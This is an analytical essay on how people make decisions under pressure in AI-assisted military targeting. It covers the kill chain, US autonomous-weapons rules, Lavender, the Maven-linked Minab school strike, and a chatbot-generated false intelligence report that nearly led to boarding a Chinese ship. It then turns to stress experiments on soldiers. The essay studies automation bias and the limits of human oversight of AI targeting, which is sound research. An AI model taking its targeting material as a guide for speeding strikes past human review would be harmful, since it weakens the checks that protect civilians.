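# Human Behaviour Under Pressure in AI-Driven Warfare, and Whether It Can Be Anticipated

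## Where do people still decide in AI-driven warfare, and how much time do they have?

AI-driven warfare is armed conflict in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps armed forces find targets, assess threats and choose actions. People remain formally responsible for the decision to use force, but they increasingly base it on a machine's output. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir that ran Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and rank targets. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes the pace as inconceivable five years earlier. Whether anyone can predict how people will behave in such conditions depends first on who they are, what they have to decide and how long they have.

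### From detection to strike

US forces break an attack on a single target into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher parked near a town. A drone's camera picks up a vehicle (find). Analysts identify it and establish its exact location (fix), and sensors follow it if it moves (track). Staff officers weigh the launcher against other targets, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and ask for approval (target). An aircraft or a missile battery then strikes (engage), and somebody checks the result (assess).

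AI is now used in nearly all of this. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a system that turns intercepted signals, imagery, network traffic and records of how people and vehicles usually move into a list of targets, which a person reviews before any strike. Summers adds that such systems also rank targets by priority, and that armed forces increasingly use generative models to reason across all of their intelligence. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, also calls for AI to compare what several sensors have collected about one target and check whether the reports agree. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the document, and NDTV published their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

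Human approval comes late in the targeting chain and involves more than one judgement. In British targeting doctrine, as Summers explains, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A missile launcher may be a lawful target, but striking it may still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of a nearby town. The legal adviser has established rules to follow, but no fixed rule settles the policy question, so it is poorly suited to being decided by software or in a hurry.

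### Who selects the target

The software in this example is an AI decision-support system, which combines data, identifies targets or recommends actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. The main US rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.

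The directive has a middle category between the two, the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. The operator must select specific targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as any tank of a given model. A missile that an officer fires at the launcher near the town is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, but a drone that the same officer sends to patrol a valley and hit any launcher of that type is autonomous. Other governments and experts define autonomous weapons differently, and Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

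Two further terms describe the person's position. Someone *in the loop* must approve each use of force, while someone *on the loop* supervises a system that acts unless they stop it, an arrangement called "operator-supervised" in the directive. The screen, data and operator may be identical in both cases, but if the operator freezes or is still thinking when time runs out, the weapon fires only if the operator is on the loop. A forecast that operators will hesitate is therefore a forecast of restraint when they are in the loop and of an unchecked attack when they are on it.

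Automated air defences are the established example of people on the loop. Summers notes that they complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits and according to parameters that a person set in advance. People therefore make much of the decision earlier, at a calmer moment, when they choose the settings and switch the system on.

Having a human in the loop guarantees less control than the phrase suggests. The Cipher Brief piece argues that reviewers contribute little unless they independently redo the machine's work, which gives up most of the speed that justified using the machine. This is somewhat overstated, and the piece itself concedes that in some workflows reviewers catch errors the software missed, including obvious ones. Witnesses raised a similar concern with Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control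 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### How long each person has

Three people matter here, and they work against different clocks: the operator at the console, the commander who authorises force, and the leader, meaning the head of state or government. For each of them the decision window is the time between a warning or recommendation and the last moment at which a decision can still matter. As a subtraction:

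decision window = time until impact (or until the target escapes) − time to detect, confirm and report − time to carry out the order

The US directive sets no minimum for any of the three. The arithmetic below uses round numbers, so it gives only the order of magnitude of the time available and does not yet cover how people use it.

The curve of the earth hides a cruise missile flying five metres above the waves from a warship's radar, mounted 20 metres up, until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. It covers that distance in about 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 40 seconds at 700 metres a second. Identification and the longer-range defences use up part of that time. A last-ditch gun that reaches two kilometres has the slower missile in range for less than seven seconds and the faster one for less than three, which is too short for anyone to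 usefully approve individual shots. The operator has to decide whether to leave the gun in automatic mode or switch it off largely before the missile is in range.

Workload often limits a commander's time to approve a target more than physics does. A launcher may drive off in ten minutes, which forces a quick decision however the headquarters is staffed, but a bunker will still be there next week. When software recommends targets faster than officers can study them, the time for each decision depends on how many recommendations they must clear. An officer who must clear 100 in an eight-hour shift has just under five minutes for each, and one who must clear 1,000 has about 29 seconds. Windows of seconds to minutes at this level result largely from staffing and the demand for targets, and a headquarters could lengthen them by adding reviewers or accepting fewer strikes.

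Faster software puts pressure on the human decision. For example, if analysts need an hour to prepare a target and a commander needs five minutes to approve it, approval takes 8 per cent of the total time. If AI cuts preparation to one minute, the same five minutes become 83 per cent. The Cipher Brief piece argues that AI can shrink observing and orienting almost to nothing, but a cycle in which a person decides still runs at human speed, and an adversary who removes the person does not face that limit. The commander does not have to shorten the approval, and could use the 59 minutes saved for a longer review. But according to Bloomberg, the revised US doctrine treats the time saved mainly as a way to act faster, with a shorter "sensor to shooter cycle".

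A national leader who wants to launch before an enemy's nuclear warheads land has minutes at most to decide. A ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from one continent to another. If detecting the attack, confirming it and calling the leader take ten minutes, and transmitting and executing a launch order takes another ten, the leader has ten minutes left. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may arrive within 15 minutes, so the same steps would leave no time to decide. A leader who trusts that enough of the country's forces will survive can wait to see whether the warheads land, so the time available depends partly on strategy and on how the country has based its weapons.

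### The rules and the push for speed

The US directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and judged that changing it would have been very significant.

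Under the procedures, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must do so again before the weapons enter service. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, break off, or request further input. Its controls must show trained operators clearly what the system will do and what they must do themselves.

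The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by objects such as incoming missiles. This removes the extra scrutiny where operators have the least time to decide. The exemption is reasonable because these weapons target materiel and a slower defence would fail. The directive also covers only weapon systems. On a plain reading, that excludes stand-alone software that recommends targets, although a strike may depend on the software as much as on the missile.

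The directive's current text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Public reports do not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Within a week of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would protect US troops, allies and partners if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 already contains a passage on systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements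 are compatible, because the passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting and the official was describing present practice.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024), and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but doesn't limit how much AI either side may use in producing the warnings and options presented to its leader, and it has no provision for verification.

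The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 favours speed. In this memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the development of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must clear away blockers. By speed he mostly meant how fast the department adopts AI, and he set no target for how fast an officer approves a strike. But one provision could still affect operators, because Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Operators would then have little time to learn where a model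 goes wrong before the next one replaced it, and a study of how they treated the old model would become outdated just as quickly.

It is uncertain whether the Pentagon will gather such evidence itself. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed ten officials responsible for ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is the obvious way to record how often operators accept, question or reject the machine's recommendations.

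### Four kinds of forecast

"Anticipating" what these people will do can mean four different things, and evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

An individual forecast states what one named person will do, for example that a particular captain will fire during a particular watch. An adversary's intelligence service would most like to have this kind of forecast, and a single event proves it right or wrong.

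A rate forecast estimates how often people in a given role will act in a certain way. For example, the estimate might be that 30 of 100 trained operators would fire in response to a particular false alarm. The forecast can be accurate without showing which 30 would fire, but then it is only modestly useful for predicting what an individual will do. The best guess for any one operator is that they will hold fire, which would be wrong three times in ten.

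A shift forecast predicts how a change in conditions will alter the rate, which is often more practical to know than the rate itself. If operators have ten seconds instead of 60, or the machine displays 95 per cent confidence instead of 60, perhaps 45 in 100 will fire instead of 30, a shift of 15 percentage points. Researchers look for such shifts in laboratory experiments and in wargames, structured exercises in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences within the game. Volunteers at a desk may fire far more or far less often than sailors at war, but having less time may still shift both groups' rates in the same direction. Researchers can infer the direction for sailors from the volunteers only if fear, training and real stakes don't change the effect of having less time, and they may.

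An error forecast lists the kinds of mistake that will occur, but not who will make them or how often. An operator may approve a misidentified target because the machine presented it with confidence, or overlook a threat that the machine did not flag. Both are forms of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output without checking it adequately. Another operator may dismiss a correct warning. These forecasts are the easiest to get right, partly because a long enough list will almost always include the mistakes that occur. They are useful when they are specific enough for a designer or trainer to act on before the mistake happens.

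## Why is it not known how people will act in fast automated combat?

To estimate that 30 of 100 operators will fire on a false alarm, a forecaster needs a count of what operators did in similar conditions. Nobody has such a count for fast combat between two armed forces that both use AI. The argument that recent wars cannot fill the gap has four premises:

1. No two equally matched armed forces have fought each other with AI helping to choose targets on both sides.
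2. How people treat a machine's recommendation depends on the particular system, on their training and on the enemy.
3. Armed forces keep their records of these decisions secret, and the records may not show what the person considered.
4. People and tactics adapt once the fighting starts.

If the premises hold, nobody can apply a rate from one war to the next with much confidence. An obvious objection is that soldiers in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran have already used AI in thousands of strikes, so the observations exist. The strength of this objection depends on what people have reported from those wars and who reported it.

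### Wars between unequal sides

The wars in Gaza and Iran don't show how people reviewing targets would act in a war between equals. In both, the side with the better targeting software also had by far the stronger air force, and its own commanders largely decided how fast reviewers had to work. An equally strong enemy would set much of the pace, because a headquarters that took an hour over each target might come under attack before it finished.

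The war in Ukraine is a closer match, since Russia and Ukraine both use very large numbers of drones and each side keeps trying to defeat the other's. But there is little evidence about how Ukrainian operators treat AI assistance, and some of it comes from the companies that build the drones. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, which makes and deploys semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the Russians camouflage them (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times keeps the final strike decision with a person, citing the risk of collateral damage.

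Matviyuk's figure is fairly credible because a manufacturer has no obvious motive to understate what its product can do. But the figure describes the software, and the companies' rule describes how they intend people to use it. Neither shows how often operators accept the targets the software proposes, or how often those accepted targets turn out to be wrong, which a forecaster would need to know. Ukrainian operators whose software misses most targets presumably get a lot of practice working without it. Operators with a more capable system would get less, so their habits could be quite different.

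### Lavender, and how far one system's users resemble another's

The best-known testimony about people reviewing AI-generated targets concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used early in the Gaza war to mark men as suspected members of Hamas. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described it to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which published their account in April 2024. They said a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the account's description of the reviewers as a "rubber stamp".

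The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

Six people who chose to speak to a critical outlet are not a representative sample, and nobody outside the military can check their figure of 20 seconds against a log. The military's statement about independent examination describes rules that officers under pressure may not have followed. The testimony makes it likely that some reviewers gave some targets very little attention, but it cannot establish how many did so or for how long.

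If the officers' account is accurate, a reviewer spending 20 seconds on each target could get through 1,000 names in about five and a half hours, and about 100 of those names would be wrong. But the officers also said that the military had given general approval for using Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had listed each person. If so, the reviews were short partly because of policy, and automation bias may explain less than it first appears to. Under stricter orders, the same officers using the same software might have taken much longer.

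The task also matters, because a person may be careless when checking whether a name belongs to a man but thorough when deciding whether a building is still a barracks. Software also varies in reliability. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Military Times cites, put the accuracy of Maven, the US system, at about 60 per cent in identifying objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures predate the version that US forces used in Iran, but they show that accepting every identification could cause more than 70 errors in 100 in poor conditions and far fewer in clear ones.

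So the wars support the claim that behaviour depends on the system and the orders, at least where the claim concerns rates. They also support part of the reply, since reports from both Gaza and Iran describe people approving targets without independently checking what the machine presented, even though the software, armed forces and type of target were all different. A forecaster would therefore have good grounds for listing that error for the next war.

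### The school in Minab

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. They planned the strikes with Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data. It ranked targets and helped planners choose weapons, according to senior US officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

One of the targets that day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

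The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. One US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Staff then entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

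According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Public accounts do not explain why imagery from about 2019 would have missed the school when a commercial satellite had photographed its playground a year earlier.

The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Both accounts may be correct. If staff wrongly believed that Maven checked for old intelligence, they could have stopped looking for it themselves even though the software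 had not malfunctioned.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and their confidence in its military classification stayed high at each stage, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings. Several reviews are much less protective when they all depend on the same record. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of missing an error. If they check separate evidence and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all trust one database entry, the figure can be as high as 20 per cent, and a fourth reviewer who trusted it too would not lower it.

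*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign held people responsible. Military Times adds that they pointed to stale data that people had curated. This account conflicts less with Bloomberg's than the headline suggests, because both begin with the outdated record. They differ on whether trust in Maven made reviewers less likely to notice that the record was outdated.

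Investigators cannot tell from one strike how much over-reliance on software mattered, because too many things went wrong at once. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it. To separate the effect of the software from those of haste and missing staff, investigators would need many comparable targets for which only one of these conditions differed.

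The Minab strike is also limited evidence of how people behave in combat. The missiles hit at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to an Iranian governor cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The site was already on the first day's target list, so most of the people who reviewed it probably did so before the war started. They faced a deadline, but nobody was shooting at their side yet.

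### What the strike rate leaves out

People often treat the number of targets as evidence that nobody can have looked at them properly. The arithmetic does not support this without knowing how many people were looking. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer with 1,000 targets has 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers who divide the list between them have about 29 minutes for each. In general:

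average time per review = reviewers × time available ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

Changing the assumptions moves the answer a long way, even with the number of targets fixed at 1,000.

| Reviewers working around the clock | Period | Reviews per target | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 24 hours | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 24 hours | 3 | 10 minutes |
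| 20 | 4 days | 1 | 1 hour 55 minutes |

Before the Iran war opened, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, according to The New Indian Express, and US forces then struck them in one day. The longer period is the more realistic estimate of the time available for review. Public accounts do not give the number of reviewers or the hours they worked. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven instead of hours, but this does not include approving the targets, which came later.

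The strike rate also fell as the war went on. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or about 450 a day after the first day. A White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days implies roughly 280 a day over the remaining 27 days. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, the time available for each target more than tripled between the first day and the later weeks. It is not known whether reviewers used the extra time to examine targets more closely. A reviewer with 29 minutes for a target can still approve it in 20 seconds and spend the rest on other work.

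Official statements have not supplied the missing information. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. This may well be true, but people also reviewed and approved the target at Minab. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon that month whether a person had verified the target's accuracy. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He was giving an opinion on a question that a proper record would answer.

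Some of the missing information may not exist even in classified files. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Hehir is campaigning for binding limits on autonomous weapons, and her article does not quote the reply in full. If her account is right, at least some strike records did not show whether AI had contributed, and they probably did not show how carefully anyone had reviewed its output.

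Casualty records are easier for outsiders to obtain, but they measure harm rather than how people made decisions. Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased when US forces introduced the technology, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. This counts against the claim that AI targeting has proved more careful. But more strikes, looser rules or worse intelligence could also have caused the increase, so it does not show how reviewers treated the machine's advice.

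### The report about a Chinese ship

Another case from the Iran war gives more detail about the people involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets repeat their account.

In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command was studying the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst gave this information to a chatbot, which combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had an AI tool write up the conclusion in the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Ynet, an Israeli news site, points out in its summary that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable.

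The US military moved to intercept a ship after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation.

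The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. According to Israel National News in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, while two described the boarding party and two described the aircraft. The much-repeated line that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. China might have answered a boarding with a diplomatic protest. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions.

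It is also unclear why officials looked again. A routine check before boarding would suggest that the safeguards worked, though late, while one officer's private doubt would suggest that luck played a large part. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that there is no public information about which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or about whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had made a mistake. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking AI output.

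Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. It is a weaker fit for the officers who planned the interception, because they apparently learned only at the end that AI had helped to write the report. Until then they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format, so training them to be sceptical of machines would not have helped.

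Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. If she is right, the weakness predates AI, and some of what was already known about it should still apply.

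The officials also had time for a second look, because assembling a boarding party and reaching a ship is slow. People operating a defence that must fire within seconds would not have that time. The case also doesn't show how often such errors occur or get caught. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports analysts circulated, how many were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones readers caught.

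### Behaviour that changes during the war

Armed forces change how they work after mistakes, so observations of how their people act go out of date. After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a second Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

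A study of how Central Command's staff treated Maven in February would therefore have described an older system by September. It is hard to say even in which direction their behaviour has changed. The new warnings may prompt reviewers to investigate doubtful targets they would once have approved. But reviewers may also take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound, much like the mistake some of them reportedly made before Minab. Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the main intelligence databases, so a reviewer who assumes it has done so will sometimes be wrong.

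The enemy also adapts. For example, soldiers who know that software is searching for their vehicles have another reason to use the camouflage that Matviyuk described. An enemy that learned from published error rates which false signals reviewers tend to accept could start producing those signals deliberately, which would make the published rates less accurate.

New software may reach a headquarters in weeks, but an officer's training and the tendency to trust an official-looking document probably change more slowly. Forecasts of the kinds of error people make should therefore stay accurate for longer than estimates of how often they make them. The observations from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran help to forecast the kinds of error, but they do not show how often errors occurred even in those wars, because nobody has published the counts.

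### The data that would show how people decided

The most useful evidence would be a log of each review, showing when a recommendation appeared, what evidence the software displayed, which files the reviewer opened, how long they spent and what they decided. The log would also need to include the software version, the number of targets waiting and how long the reviewer had been on shift. An analyst could then compare the same people's decisions at busy and quiet times and begin to see how time pressure changes them.

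Approval rates alone would be misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and reviewers approve 900. The approval rate is 90 per cent whether they rejected exactly the 100 wrong targets or rejected 100 at random and so approved about 90 wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, investigators would have to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, including those that reviewers rejected. This is difficult because rejected targets are usually not tracked, while a struck target at least leaves damage that someone may examine.

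Planting errors during exercises would avoid much of the problem. Trainers could add targets with known faults to the queue, such as a supposed barracks with a playground in the latest image, and count how many reviewers noticed. If 60 of 100 reviewers missed the fault, the estimated miss rate for similar reviewers in the same conditions would be 60 per cent, give or take about ten percentage points. Trainers could repeat the test with shorter deadlines, or with the software showing higher confidence, to measure how much the rate changes. The rate in war could still differ, because reviewers in an exercise know that nobody will die.

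A log cannot record what a person was thinking. Someone who keeps an image open for ten minutes may be studying it or talking on the phone. Short interviews at the end of a shift would help if they took place before anyone knew the results of the strikes, because people who know the outcome tend to remember their doubts differently. For cases like the Chinese ship, armed forces would need to record every faulty AI-assisted report that a reader caught in time, along with the total number of AI-assisted reports in circulation.

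## What does extreme pressure do to a person's judgement?

Armed forces have published no logs of how reviewers and commanders made decisions in recent wars, so forecasters have to rely on studies of people under pressure in experiments and training. Psychologists call most of these pressures "stress", which covers several different things. Sleep would help an officer who misreads a radar track because they are tired, but not one who misreads it because they think a missile is coming.

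### The pressures behind the word "stress"

Lack of time can spoil a decision even when nobody is frightened. Suppose a reviewer has one minute to check six sources about a target, and each takes 20 seconds. The reviewer gets through three. If only one source shows that the building is a clinic, and it could be any of the six, the reviewer misses it half the time, however skilled they are. Too much information has a similar effect. If there are 12 sources and still only one shows the clinic, the reviewer misses it three times in four.

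Personal danger causes fear, which extra time may not reduce. Fatigue builds over hours or days, and only rest removes it. Responsibility for other people's deaths can weigh on someone who is safe. It can make them more likely to fire to protect their own side, or to hold fire to spare civilians.

These pressures fall unevenly on the people who make the decisions.

| Pressure | Remote operator | Ship's officer | Head of state |
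|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | Depends mainly on the queue of targets | Seconds to minutes against a missile | Minutes if warheads may be on their way, otherwise often days |
| Danger to oneself | Usually low | High | Possible, if the capital is a target |
| Too much information | High | High | Lower, because advisers filter it |
| Fatigue | Long shifts and night work | Broken sleep for days or weeks | Builds up in a long crisis |
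| Responsibility for deaths | People near the target, sometimes visible on screen | The crew, and anyone the ship hits by mistake | Possibly millions |

A forecaster can therefore learn only so much about a drone operator who sleeps at home from a study of exhausted infantry.

### Soldiers who believed the danger was real

In the 1950s a team of US Army-funded psychologists struggled to frighten soldiers. They marched men 12 miles, allowed them little sleep and set off small charges of TNT about ten yards from their foxholes, but found no sign of stress. They then sent men over rope bridges 60 feet up while live rounds passed overhead, and most of the men reported excitement and enjoyment. Finally they harassed a group living on cold rations for three days and nights, while a control group played cards in comfort. The two groups performed equally well, and the card players tended to be more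 upset. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) concluded that soldiers generally don't believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat.

The team therefore began staging accidents. In one experiment a recruit sat alone at a radio outpost in a canyon, believing he was on a field exercise. After about 25 minutes he overheard reports that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place, and then a hidden charge exploded nearby. His transmitter seemed to have failed. He was told that a helicopter would fetch him, but that nobody knew where he was and he would have to repair the radio. The experimenters used hidden wires to time his work. Control groups had to make the same repair without the explosions, either to continue the exercise or to receive food and water.

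Ten of the 29 men under apparent fire abandoned their posts, and none of the 40 controls did. With so few men, the true rate for similar recruits could plausibly be between about 20 and 53 per cent. The men who stayed were on average no slower than the controls, but their times varied more on three of the four measures, so an average would have predicted any one man's time less accurately than it did for the controls.

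Still, running away was not necessarily bad judgement, since a man who believes that shells are falling around him and that his rescuers have lost him may be right to leave.

A second experiment is closer to the position of a remote operator, because each man was himself safe. He connected some wires in a bunker and threw a switch, and an explosion followed in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom asked whether he had done the wiring correctly, then said that someone was badly hurt and that he must telephone for help. The telephone didn't work. The controls had less urgent reasons to repair it, since some thought they were taking a test and others thought they were ordering rations. Yet the 28 men told of the injury were slower on average than the controls to begin the repair and to complete two wiring tasks, although they reacted just as fast to a warning light.

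The experiment shows how guilt and urgency can affect people after a mistake, so it can help predict how an operator might act after learning that a strike hit the wrong building. It is weaker evidence about the decision to strike, because repairing a telephone from a booklet takes concentration but does not involve deciding whether a target is hostile. Bialek himself told the symposium that the team's measures did not cover the range of behaviour relevant to combat.

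*Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) argued that research using simulated threats works only if people believe the threat is real. *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (Berkun, 1964) confirmed that trainees performed worse on average under threat, including on a flight that they thought was about to crash-land. More experienced soldiers did better than trainees under threat but worse without it, so threat reduced their performance less than it reduced the trainees', or even improved it. A forecaster who applied the effect measured in recruits to a veteran crew could therefore get even its direction wrong.

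Nobody could ethically repeat these experiments. The men had not volunteered, could not withdraw, and believed that they might die or that they had maimed someone. The experimenters kept medical staff nearby, had psychologists explain the deception immediately afterwards, and found no lasting ill effects when they interviewed the men one or two weeks later. But they did not follow up after that, and recruits may not complain freely to researchers working for the Army. US law now bars the Defense Department, with narrow exceptions, from funding experiments on people who have not given informed consent. Telling participants that the shells are fake would also defeat the purpose of the experiment, because they would have little reason to run.

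Researchers can avoid deceiving participants by measuring people in real combat. *Stress in Combat* (Davis, 1956) describes scientists doing this during an engagement in Korea. Such measurement remains difficult, and *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* cites operational security and ethics board restrictions as reasons researchers use simulations instead.

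### Exhaustion

Exhaustion is easier to study, because armed forces already exhaust people in training. Harris Lieberman and colleagues at the US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine gave the same computer tests to officers in the Rangers, an elite Army unit, and trainees for the Navy's SEALs during combat-like exercises. The officers had served nine years on average and the trainees about three. Every mental function tested, from reaction time and vigilance to memory and logical reasoning, got much worse in both groups. *The fog of war*, the team's paper, describes the losses as greater than those alcohol intoxication typically causes.

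SEAL trainees who had slept for one hour out of 73 averaged more than 15 errors on a test of quick decisions, up from one or two, according to Military.com's *Soldiers "Drunk" with Fatigue* (2003).

The men were short of sleep and under physical and mental strain at the same time, so it is difficult to say which pressure caused the harm. Lack of sleep is a strong candidate. *Understanding stressors in combination*, a recent review, cites research on survival training in which going without sleep harmed thinking more than going without food did. If lack of sleep was the cause, the results apply to a ship's officer after days of broken sleep and to a leader late in a long crisis, but much less to a rested operator at the start of a shift.

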